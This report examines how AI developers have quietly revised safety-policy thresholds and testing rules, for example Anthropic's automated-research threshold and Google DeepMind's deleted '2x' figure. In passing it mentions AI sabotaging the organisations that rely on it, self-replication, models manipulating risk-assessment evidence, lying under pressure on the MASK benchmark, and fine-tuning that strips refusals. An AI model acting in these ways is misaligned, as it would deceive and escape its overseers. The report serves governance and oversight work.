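# Unannounced changes to the thresholds in frontier AI safety policies

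## What safety frameworks promise and how their revisions are recorded

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will handle catastrophic risk from its most capable models. It states which abilities would make a model too dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve developers have published such policies. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them, but each company still writes its own and decides when to change it.

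Seven of the twelve companies have changed their safety frameworks, some several times. Anyone who wants to know what a company has promised therefore needs to know which version to read and whether the company explained how it differs from the previous one.

### The parts of a commitment

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and traced how individual promises changed between them. One promise in that collection, from the framework that Meta published in February 2025, is simple enough to show how the documents work. If evaluations indicated that a model gave "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic outcome, Meta would "not release the frontier AI externally". Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from having the model, compared with what that person could do without it. (Meta has since replaced the rule.)

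The rule has the form "if X, then we will do Y", which people who write about these policies call an if-then commitment. "Significant uplift" is its capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or other action. Meta runs evaluations to test whether a model has reached that level. If it has, Meta keeps the model inside the company while staff add safeguards to reduce the risk to a level that Meta classes as moderate.

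All of these have to hold for the rule to have any effect. If nobody tests for the threshold, it never triggers, and if a test result obliges nobody to act, the company can ignore it. A company could therefore loosen the rule by raising the bar for "significant", testing less often, or changing "will not release" to "may decide not to release". Any of these changes would leave most of the sentence's wording the same.

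Other thresholds are more specific than Meta's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four. One covers AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another covers AI that could stand in for the few specialists able to design new weapons of this kind. A third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and a fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. For the first of these, Anthropic lists the protections it plans to maintain, including classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous use), access controls for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", while OpenAI grades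 capabilities as High or Critical.

Safety frameworks contain much more than threshold rules. A useful way to follow changes in them is to track each commitment, a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, in terms ranging from "must" to "may". Zhu traced 73 commitments from Anthropic's first framework, 49 from Meta's and 41 from OpenAI's. These include commitments on which outside experts may test a model, what the company will publish, who signs off on a release, how often the company will review the framework, and how staff will protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy).

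### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks on 19 September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original policy as defining levels of capability and matching each to a set of required protections, which Anthropic named AI Safety Levels. If the protections for the next level were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) later summarised this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

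OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, a wider group of companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Naver, the South Korean internet company, published its framework in June 2024, and the start-up Magic published one in July. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA all published theirs within two weeks of each other in February 2025.

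In March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed the same twelve developers. It also listed six companies that had signed in Seoul but published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Among the other signatories, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead of publishing a safety policy, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhu's count in September 2026 was still twelve.

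Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have each issued a single labelled version. The other seven developers have produced 26 versions between them.

| Developer | Framework | Versions and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023); 2.0 (15 Oct 2024); 2.1 (31 Mar 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 Feb 2026); 3.1 (2 Apr 2026); 3.2 (29 Apr 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) |
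| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023); 2 (15 Apr 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 Feb 2025); 3.0 (22 Sep 2025); 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, later Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Draft (10 Feb 2025); second draft (20 Feb 2025); 20 Aug 2025; 30 Dec 2025; 30 Jun 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, later Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025); 2 (7 Apr 2026) |
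| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025); second version (Feb 2026) |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | First version (17 Jun 2024); 2.0 (7 Jul 2026) |

These dates come from Zhu's collection, which ends in September 2026. Anthropic's record extends later because the company keeps a page that lists every version. Anthropic last updated that page on 2 December 2026 but did not add a new numbered version, so the newest is still 3.4, from July.

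The "last updated" date shows that something on the page changed, but not necessarily a commitment. Anthropic also uses the page for material related to the framework. On 10 February 2026, for instance, it published a report there on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and on 24 March it posted a revised policy on how employees can report violations. Neither entry recorded a new version of the RSP.

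### Four ways of accounting for a revision

Twenty-six framework versions from seven developers include nineteen revisions, counting each pair of consecutive versions as one. For most revisions, the developer published a revision account, its own statement of what had changed. Zhu sorts these accounts into four forms.

The most complete is the redline, a copy of the new text that marks every addition and deletion. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it has done so for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4. That is five of its eight revisions. (Zhu's main text has five of seven, but nine versions make eight revisions, and the paper's full list of pairs agrees.)

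A redline shows every edit, but readers have to work out which ones change a commitment. Zhu found fifteen edits in the redline for version 3.1. Six were editorial, such as the new version number and date, and the other nine added up to five changes in Anthropic's commitments. For two of those five, nothing Anthropic published explained which way the commitment had moved.

Six revisions came with an itemised list of changes, usually a dated changelog near the end of the document. Anthropic provided one each for versions 2.0 and 2.1, OpenAI for version 2, Google DeepMind for version 3.1, Meta for version 2, and Microsoft for its February 2026 text. The lists vary a lot in size. OpenAI's has twelve numbered items, and Microsoft's has six items in 291 words.

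Developers described another four revisions in prose: Google DeepMind's versions 2.0 and 3.0, Naver's version 2.0 and Anthropic's version 3.0. These accounts explain the reasons for changes well, but a long one may list few changes. Anthropic (2026) presented its announcement of version 3.0 as a discussion of "some of the thinking behind the changes", and the policy's changelog has only a short entry that calls the version a comprehensive rewrite and links to that announcement. Zhu measured the whole account at more than 14,000 words and found three discrete items in it. Microsoft's changelog has twice as many items in about a fiftieth of the space.

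xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions. The first hardly needed one, since it separated two drafts ten days apart and altered a single commitment. But in its June 2026 version xAI altered, dropped or added 44 commitments, and the only way to find them is to put the two texts side by side.

The format for recording changes depends more on the revision than on the company. Anthropic has used redlines, lists and prose at different times, and its largest rewrite is among the revisions without a redline. Google DeepMind switched from prose to a list.

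A company sometimes describes the same revision differently in different places. When Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April 2026, it described "two minor updates" on its policy page, plus some smaller edits for style and clarity. One update clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and the other made explicit that the company remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. In the changelog at the back of the policy, Anthropic listed a third point, about how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, the assessments of its models that it publishes every three to six months. It also acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold there, while on the web page it presented that edit as a clearer definition. Both descriptions are defensible, and both treat the revision as minor overall, but someone who read only the web page would have seen a shorter list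 and come away with a milder impression of the changes.

Anthropic also records changes outside its accounts of particular policy versions. The table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, with separate headings for the thresholds on automated AI research and on novel weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives former goals from the company's roadmap, a companion to the policy that sets out planned safety work. Anthropic moves a goal to the archive once it has completed or meaningfully modified it. One goal, on finding ways around its own safeguards, left the roadmap in October 2026 after Anthropic reported completing it. The safeguards that Anthropic now lists beside its thresholds come partly from the roadmap, so a change to a roadmap goal can alter what the company plans to do at a threshold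 without producing a new version of the policy, and therefore without a redline.

This makes Anthropic the best-documented of the seven developers. It is also the only one whose current policy could be checked for this report for a promise about how revisions are recorded. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog, but it doesn't specify how detailed the entries must be. Under the same heading, the entry for version 3.4 explains five changes one by one, while the entry for version 3.0 is short and has a link.

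### Material, silent and partially announced changes

Whether an account of a revision is good enough depends on what readers can learn from it about a particular commitment. A small change by Microsoft shows how to judge this.

In its first framework, Microsoft promised that every six months it would hold "an explicit discussion on how this framework may need to be improved". In the February 2026 version, it changed the interval to "at least every twelve months". The corresponding line in Microsoft's changelog reads, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

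The change is material. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six features of a commitment:

- its scope
- the threshold or trigger that sets it off
- who is responsible for it
- how strongly it binds
- what the company will disclose
- what consequence follows

Here the trigger changed, because Microsoft no longer has to hold a review once six months have passed. Rewording at the same strength, moving a paragraph and fixing a typo are not material. Some cases depend on small differences in wording. If a company promises to test for a range of dangers "including" four named ones and later drops one of the four, Zhu treats that as material, because the original wording guaranteed tests for all four. If the list had been introduced with "for example", dropping an item would not be material, because the rule would stand without it.

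A person who read only Microsoft's changelog would know that the timing of updates had changed, but "adjusting" fits a move from six months to three as well as one from six months to twelve. The reference to regulation might even suggest a stricter schedule. Zhu calls this a partially announced change, in which the company names the commitment, or the class of commitments it belongs to, without saying what changed or in which direction.

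Microsoft would have announced the change if it had written that reviews would now take place every twelve months instead of every six. Anthropic did roughly this in October 2024, when it lengthened the interval between its comprehensive model assessments. In the changelog, Anthropic gave the new interval of six months, noted that it "was previously three months", and explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Readers therefore had the information they needed to dispute Anthropic's reasoning.

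If Microsoft had left the line out, the change would have been silent. A silent change is a material change that the revision account does not identify. A phrase such as "refined processes" could refer to almost anything, so Zhu gives credit for naming a class of commitments only if the class is specific enough for a reader to find the affected passages. Only the developer's own publications count, so a change explained only in an employee's personal post is still silent. The xAI revisions get a separate label because there is no account to compare them with.

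The distinction between announced and partially announced changes is not always obvious. Zhu first coded the Microsoft line as an announcement, then changed the coding after three fresh passes by a language model all gave a different result. The distinction matters because the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that an account does not identify, depends on whether partial announcements count as silent.

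None of these terms describes a motive. Microsoft's stated reason for its change is plausible. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, and Microsoft probably had this obligation in mind. Whoever wrote the changelog may have been thinking about matching the code and not about how often reviews would happen, but either way, readers of the changelog don't learn that the reviews could now be half as frequent.

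### The auditor's baseline

Twelve months between reviews is hardly alarming, and a company may have good reasons to relax a promise it made with little experience of keeping it. Problems arise later, when somebody checks whether the company is doing what it promised.

Suppose an auditor finds in 2027 that Microsoft let eleven months pass between two reviews of its framework. Microsoft would have kept the promise in the current text but missed the deadline in the 2025 text by five months. An auditor with only the current text would have no reason to suspect that the deadline was once shorter, and the changelog line about "adjusting" the cadence does not give the old figure. In Zhu's words, such an auditor "inherits every silent change as the new baseline".

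A narrow compliance audit is right to judge a company against its current framework, since it would be unfair to hold the company to a promise it has openly replaced. But such an audit doesn't show whether the company's protections are getting stronger or weaker as its models become more capable, which regulators and the public are more likely to care about. A company could pass every compliance audit while loosening its commitments with each version. Researchers who grade frameworks have a related problem, since a grade given to the 2025 text applies to a promise that may no longer exist.

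The effect also builds up over successive versions. If Microsoft later moved its reviews from every twelve months to every eighteen, a reader comparing the new version with the previous one would not see that the interval was originally six months.

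## How capability thresholds were rewritten

A company can rewrite a capability threshold so that a model needs more or less ability to reach it, or make the threshold harder for anyone to check. Most rewrites since 2023 did at least one of these, usually in a way that gave the company more freedom, and the companies' own descriptions seldom made this clear.

### Google DeepMind removes a number

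Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reached it if it "can or has been used" to make AI development substantially faster, "e.g. 2x". In version 3.0, seven months later, the company cut "can or" and "e.g. 2x". Under the new wording, a model reached the threshold only if it "has been used" to speed up development substantially.

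Removing "can" substantially changed when a model crosses the threshold. Suppose tests show that a new model could double the pace of research at Google, but few teams have started using it. Under version 2.0, the model has already crossed the threshold, and the company has some time to prepare before research speeds up. Under version 3.0, it doesn't cross until researchers have used it and progress has already sped up.

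The deleted number was the only guide to how much acceleration counted as substantial. A finding that progress had doubled would once have largely settled whether the threshold was met, but Google DeepMind can now decide that for itself. The deletion is still formally a smaller change, because "e.g." marked the number as an example, and under Zhu's rule for illustrative lists it would not be material.

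Google DeepMind said in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had sharpened its definitions. This is partly true, since staff can check whether they have used a model for research but can only estimate what it might do. But the same edit also raised the threshold and made the amount of acceleration vaguer. Someone who read only that the definitions were sharper would have had no reason to suspect either change.

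### OpenAI's categories and xAI's dishonesty limit

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In version 2, released in April 2025, it kept only the high and critical levels and set thresholds in three areas: cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. It put nuclear and radiological threats and autonomous replication on a list of topics it studies without fixed thresholds. OpenAI openly announced that it had removed persuasion from the framework and would deal with it through its usage rules and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

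Removing a risk area from a safety policy is hard to classify as raising or lowering its threshold. Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored high on persuasion after safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's list of risk areas in April 2025, so the framework no longer blocks the release of a model because of its persuasive ability, however strong.

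In biology, version 2 raised the bar for High for models that help experts. The 2023 definition included a model that enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. Under version 2, such help counts only at Critical, and only if the new threat would be highly dangerous. High now covers help that lets people with basic technical training create known threats. Version 2 also dropped the low and medium grades, so a change from low to medium no longer gives warning before OpenAI decides that a model has reached High.

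xAI had something unusual in its framework, a limit that outsiders could check. Its models had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark in which a model comes under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a qualitative criterion. As with its other revisions, xAI published no account of the change.

The old limit of one in two was generous, and xAI might well apply the new criterion more strictly. But it is certainly harder to test. Anyone with access to the model could have run the benchmark and shown that xAI was over the old limit, while outsiders can't do the same with a judgement that xAI makes for itself.

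### Anthropic's replication threshold becomes a checkpoint

In Anthropic's first policy, autonomous replication and adaptation was a capability threshold. The term roughly means a model's ability to copy itself to new machines, keep itself running and get around obstacles without human help. A model with this ability would automatically have needed stricter safeguards. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches a checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but doesn't have to put them in place.

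Anthropic explained this change fully in the changelog. It had chosen the original threshold to have something in place while it developed "a better sense of potential threats", and had since concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not require the next set of protections. In effect, the change made mandatory safeguards harder to trigger, because a model now needed some other dangerous ability. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 mentions replication.

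This was a real loosening, but Anthropic announced it as clearly as the longer testing interval in the same version.

### A weapons threshold that moved in both directions

Anthropic was less clear when it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It had added an early version in March 2025, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) applied the threshold to AI that could significantly help threat actors make weapons more harmful than any past catastrophe. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in version 3.3, on 26 May, and listed no further change to it in version 3.4.

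| Part of the threshold | April 2026 wording | Wording since May 2026 | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | "significantly help" threat actors | "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts | Harder to reach |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | More precise |
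| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to reach |
| Point of comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier to test |

Whether the threshold rose depends on the model. A model that greatly speeds up a weapons team's work, but can't replace the rare specialist the team lacks, could meet the April wording but not the May wording. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for weapons about as bad as COVID-19, would meet the May wording but not the April wording. Zhu counts a commitment that is strengthened in one respect and weakened in another as weakened, and flags the change as mixed.

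That rule seems a little harsh here, because the fixed comparison with 2023 is an improvement. Without a fixed date, each new model is compared with a baseline that already includes the latest models. Each might then add only modest help, and no single release would ever cross the threshold, even if the total help grew enormously.

On its policy page and in the changelog, Anthropic described the edit as a revision "to better track the threat model of concern", without saying whether it raised or lowered the threshold. The redline for version 3.3 shows the old and new wording, so anyone who opened it could see the change.

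The difference affects how to read later results. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon, but fell short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent". It held this view "with some uncertainty". This judgement uses the May wording and leaves open the question under the April wording, which was whether the model could significantly help a team that already has expert backing.

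### Automated AI research, from version 2.0 to 3.1

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of these.

| Version | What would cross the threshold | How Anthropic described the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (Oct 2024) | Automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" | A new threshold, and a possible early warning for other fields |
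| 2.1 (Mar 2025) | The same two abilities, as separate levels | The existing thresholds "disaggregated" |
| 3.0 (Feb 2026) | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year | A comprehensive rewrite |
| 3.1 (Apr 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, or doubling the progress expected without AI | No significant change of substance (web page); "some substantive changes" (changelog) |
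| 3.4 (Jul 2026) | Replacing all research staff, or doubling both the progress expected without AI and the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much | Steady or slowing progress does not count |

Effective scaling is the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms. In version 2.1, Anthropic split the threshold but kept both abilities, which let it set different safeguards for each. It made a larger change in version 3.0, the 2026 rewrite, by removing the lower threshold, for entry-level research. On 10 February, two weeks before that version took effect, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

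The remaining threshold was much higher. Under version 3.1, the model has to be able to replace Anthropic's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, or else AI has to bring about a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had a decent reason to abandon the entry-level threshold, which it could no longer assess with confidence, but the replacement gives notice much later. Anthropic seems aware of this, as it notes beside the new threshold that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards.

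The new threshold is broader in one respect, because it covers research in any field where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. But for now Anthropic tests only for automation of AI research, which it considers easier to assess and dangerous enough on its own.

Anthropic's two descriptions differ on version 3.1. On its web page, the company explained that the version 3.0 wording about doubling progress could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that AI doubles researchers' productivity. Anthropic wrote that it meant the first, and that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance.

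Those readings differ greatly, as the numbers in a footnote to the policy show. If computing power grows 3x and algorithms become 3x more efficient in a normal year, the effective scaleup is 9x. Two years of progress in one year would then be 9 × 9, or 81x. If computing power still grows only 3x that year, algorithms have to become 27x more efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate.

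Tripling the pace of algorithmic research takes more than triple the labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments count equally. In that model, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a range of four to nine times. The figure rises to perhaps ten once the faster pace has used up the easier discoveries. These estimates are very uncertain, but they are close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report from using internal models.

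On the productivity reading, a reader of version 3.0 could have expected the threshold to be met once AI made researchers twice as productive. Under version 3.1, AI would have to make them roughly four to ten times as productive. If Anthropic meant the harder test all along, the change corrected a misunderstanding, but Anthropic still chose the harder of two tests that its original wording allowed.

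The web page also doesn't mention a change in the baseline. The phrase Anthropic quoted from version 3.0 compares progress with 2018–2024, a past period whose rate of progress anyone can try to measure. Version 3.1 instead uses the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", which nobody can observe. The new baseline raises the threshold if spending on computing power would have made progress faster than in 2018–2024 even without AI contributions, and lowers it if progress would have slowed down. Either way, the threshold became harder to test. The changelog is more accurate than the web page, because in it Anthropic acknowledged substantive changes meant to "better reflect our underlying intent".

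### When AI doubles progress and the threshold stays uncrossed

In July 2026 Anthropic changed the baseline again. To meet the threshold under version 3.4, progress must be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. A smaller edit further down requires that a continuing trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

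The footnote's numbers also fit a hypothetical case in which 9x a year was the fastest sustained progress before AI began to help. Good ideas then become harder to find, and progress without AI would have slowed to 3x a year, but AI does so much of the research that progress stays at 9x. The company is now making two years of no-AI progress in one year (3 × 3 = 9). AI has doubled the rate of progress, but under version 3.4 the threshold is not crossed, because 9x is no faster than before and crossing it would take 81x a year (9 × 9).

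The same arithmetic shows how the two versions differ in other cases. The table compares only the rates and omits the further conditions about AI's share of the credit and future acceleration.

| Yearly progress without AI | Actual yearly progress | Compared with the no-AI rate | Compared with the earlier record of 9x | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 81x | 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast | Doubled | Doubled |
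| 3x | 9x | 2 times as fast | No faster | Doubled | Not doubled |
| 3x | 27x | 3 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | Doubled | Not doubled |
| 27x | 81x | 1.3 times as fast | 2 times as fast | Not doubled | Not doubled |

In the last row, most of the progress comes from growth in computing power, so it isn't attributed to AI under either version. The threshold rose in the two middle rows. In the third row, AI triples the pace of progress, but the company still hasn't reached the threshold under the new version.

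Anthropic listed no change to this threshold in its changelogs for versions 3.2 and 3.3, so the April wording should have applied until 8 July. Under that wording, the case where AI holds progress at 9x meets the doubling test. It is less clear whether it would have crossed the whole threshold, since steady progress arguably doesn't point towards acceleration. But the condition was only that it "could", so the natural answer is that the threshold was crossed, or at least that Anthropic would have had trouble denying it.

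Anthropic addressed this case openly in the version 3.4 changelog, saying it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were constant or slowing, even if progress were still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. It reasoned that forces slowing progress might keep offsetting AI's contribution, so the trend would continue without accelerating. The threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", where AI improves AI at a growing rate, and Anthropic conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

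That account of the threshold's purpose is fair, and the new comparison with an observed record is easier to check than a purely imagined baseline. But some of the dangers at this threshold don't depend on the pace of progress. In the same row of the policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The same warning would apply if AI were doing most of the research just to keep progress at 9x.

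The added comparison also requires the company to judge when AI's contributions became significant. Progress before that point counts toward the baseline that later progress has to double, so choosing a later date can make the threshold harder to reach.

### The November 2026 determination

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had not yet met the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it believed its models were a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Under version 3.4, attributing the initial speed-up to other causes could count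 against crossing the threshold in two ways. It removes that speed-up from the evidence for AI-driven acceleration, and if the faster pace counts as progress before significant AI help, it raises the record that later progress has to beat.

METR then reviewed an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. This is indeed less than 2, but few readers of the public version would have guessed how close it was. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

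METR published a broader investigation on the same day, 5 November. As Cotra summarises it, capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, and AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable reading, but the comparison is with one earlier year rather than with the fastest sustained pace over three model generations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the difference matters.

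By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a prospectus that describes the risks to investors. It filed the first version on 26 October and an amendment on 2 November. The amendment added that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

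Eight days later, in a second amendment quoted by Zinner, Anthropic stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a line stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

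The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. In it, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing all of its researchers and engineers. METR (2026) evaluated the model separately, using access to it and some information from Anthropic. It also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but called it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results.

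The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model, while the determination in the prospectus concerns the pace of progress across models. Since version 3.1 at the latest, the pace test has covered acceleration that Anthropic can "observe or expect". This part of the wording is more cautious than Google DeepMind's because it lets Anthropic act on a forecast, whereas Google DeepMind's applies only once models have already accelerated progress. Anthropic had reason to want the extra time. In the November filings, it acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

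The drawback is that the determination rests on forecasts outsiders cannot check. According to Zinner, METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted material, and in the prospectus Anthropic doesn't specify which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

It is also unclear what follows from the determination. Under version 3.4, a model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. Anthropic must send any heavily redacted Risk Report covering such a model to an outside reviewer. But Anthropic concluded that it met the threshold through its overall pace, and did not attribute this to any current model. Read literally, the policy may not yet require that review, even though Anthropic says the acceleration the policy was written for is expected or under way. The company wrote on 10 November that it was still "evaluating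 the implications". Two days later, Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

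## How evaluation rules were changed

A company can weaken a capability threshold without changing its wording, by testing less often, putting less effort into each test or keeping outside testers away. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver have all loosened rules about when and how to test their models, or who tests them. Anthropic explained most of its first round of changes well. Most of the later changes are much harder to find in the companies' publications.

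### The 2023 schedule

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to test its models for the next safety level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as well as extra computing power. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains that come after the main training, for example from fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) or better tools.

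Anthropic also designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a safety buffer of 6x, so that a test would trigger when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests, which was a 4x increase in effective compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, so the test triggers at 100. In the worst case, staff test the model at 99 units, find nothing, and test again at 396. The test now triggers while the model is still a third below the dangerous level, so training can continue while staff finish the evaluation. With a 3x buffer, the test would trigger at 200 units. Staff could then find nothing at 199 and not test again until 796, well past the dangerous level.

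The policy also had a rough budget for elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. A model counted as dangerous if it already had the relevant ability or could gain it through extra work costing less than 1% of its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers had to consider what someone could achieve with up to $1 million. Anthropic included this budget because anyone who stole the weights could modify the model. The company noted that fine-tuning within the budget could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals.

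### Fewer numbers and more argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October as version 2.0, kept the 4x trigger but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the buffer and the 1% budget. Anthropic listed all of these changes in the changelog. It wrote that the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, that specific methods go out of date as research moves on, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Testers would now match the effort expected of real attackers and informally forecast how much a model's results would improve with further training.

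These are good reasons. The 6x figure relied on Anthropic knowing how far below the dangerous level a test would trigger, and nobody could estimate this with confidence. The 1% budget was also somewhat arbitrary, since a government that stole a model might spend far more. But outsiders could use the numbers to check whether the company had done enough, which is much harder to do with a term like "realistic attackers".

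Elicitation was already a weak point. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the new version, quotes a report in which Anthropic expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the abilities of Claude 3. Anthropic also acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments on the post that the model was so far below the thresholds that it was unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation. That was probably true in 2024, but the argument gets weaker as models approach a threshold.

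The post also criticises a less obvious part of the new schedule. Under version 2.0, staff "routinely" make a preliminary check of whether a model has gained 4x in effective compute, or six months' worth of later improvements, since its last full assessment, and they have to assess it fully only if it has. If they check after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, they could miss the six-month mark without breaking the rule. The Anthropic employee read the policy as promising an assessment at least every six months. The critic thought this was surely the intention, but wanted Anthropic to say so explicitly so that outsiders could hold the company to it. Another commenter defended the change because the old rule seemed to require staff to finish each round within three months of finishing the last, and Anthropic had recently missed that deadline by three days.

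Version 2.0 also has no explicit promise to run these tests in the middle of a training run, although Anthropic planned to track effective compute during training. The changelog doesn't specifically mention this difference.

The largest change was in how Anthropic decides whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2023, it used preset tests, including a set of autonomy tasks with a pass mark of 50%. Under version 2.0, it must instead make an affirmative case that the model is far enough below each threshold. Staff identify the most likely routes to catastrophe, test for the skills each route requires, try to elicit those skills as an attacker would, and forecast how the results might change before the next assessment. If they can't make the case, Anthropic must act as though the model has crossed the threshold. The company argued that preset tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early,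 and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

This is stricter in one respect, because uncertainty now counts against release. The change affected Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an online news article, the company had not determined that the model needed its stricter ASL-3 protections (the third of its AI Safety Levels), but applied them because it could not clearly rule out the risk.

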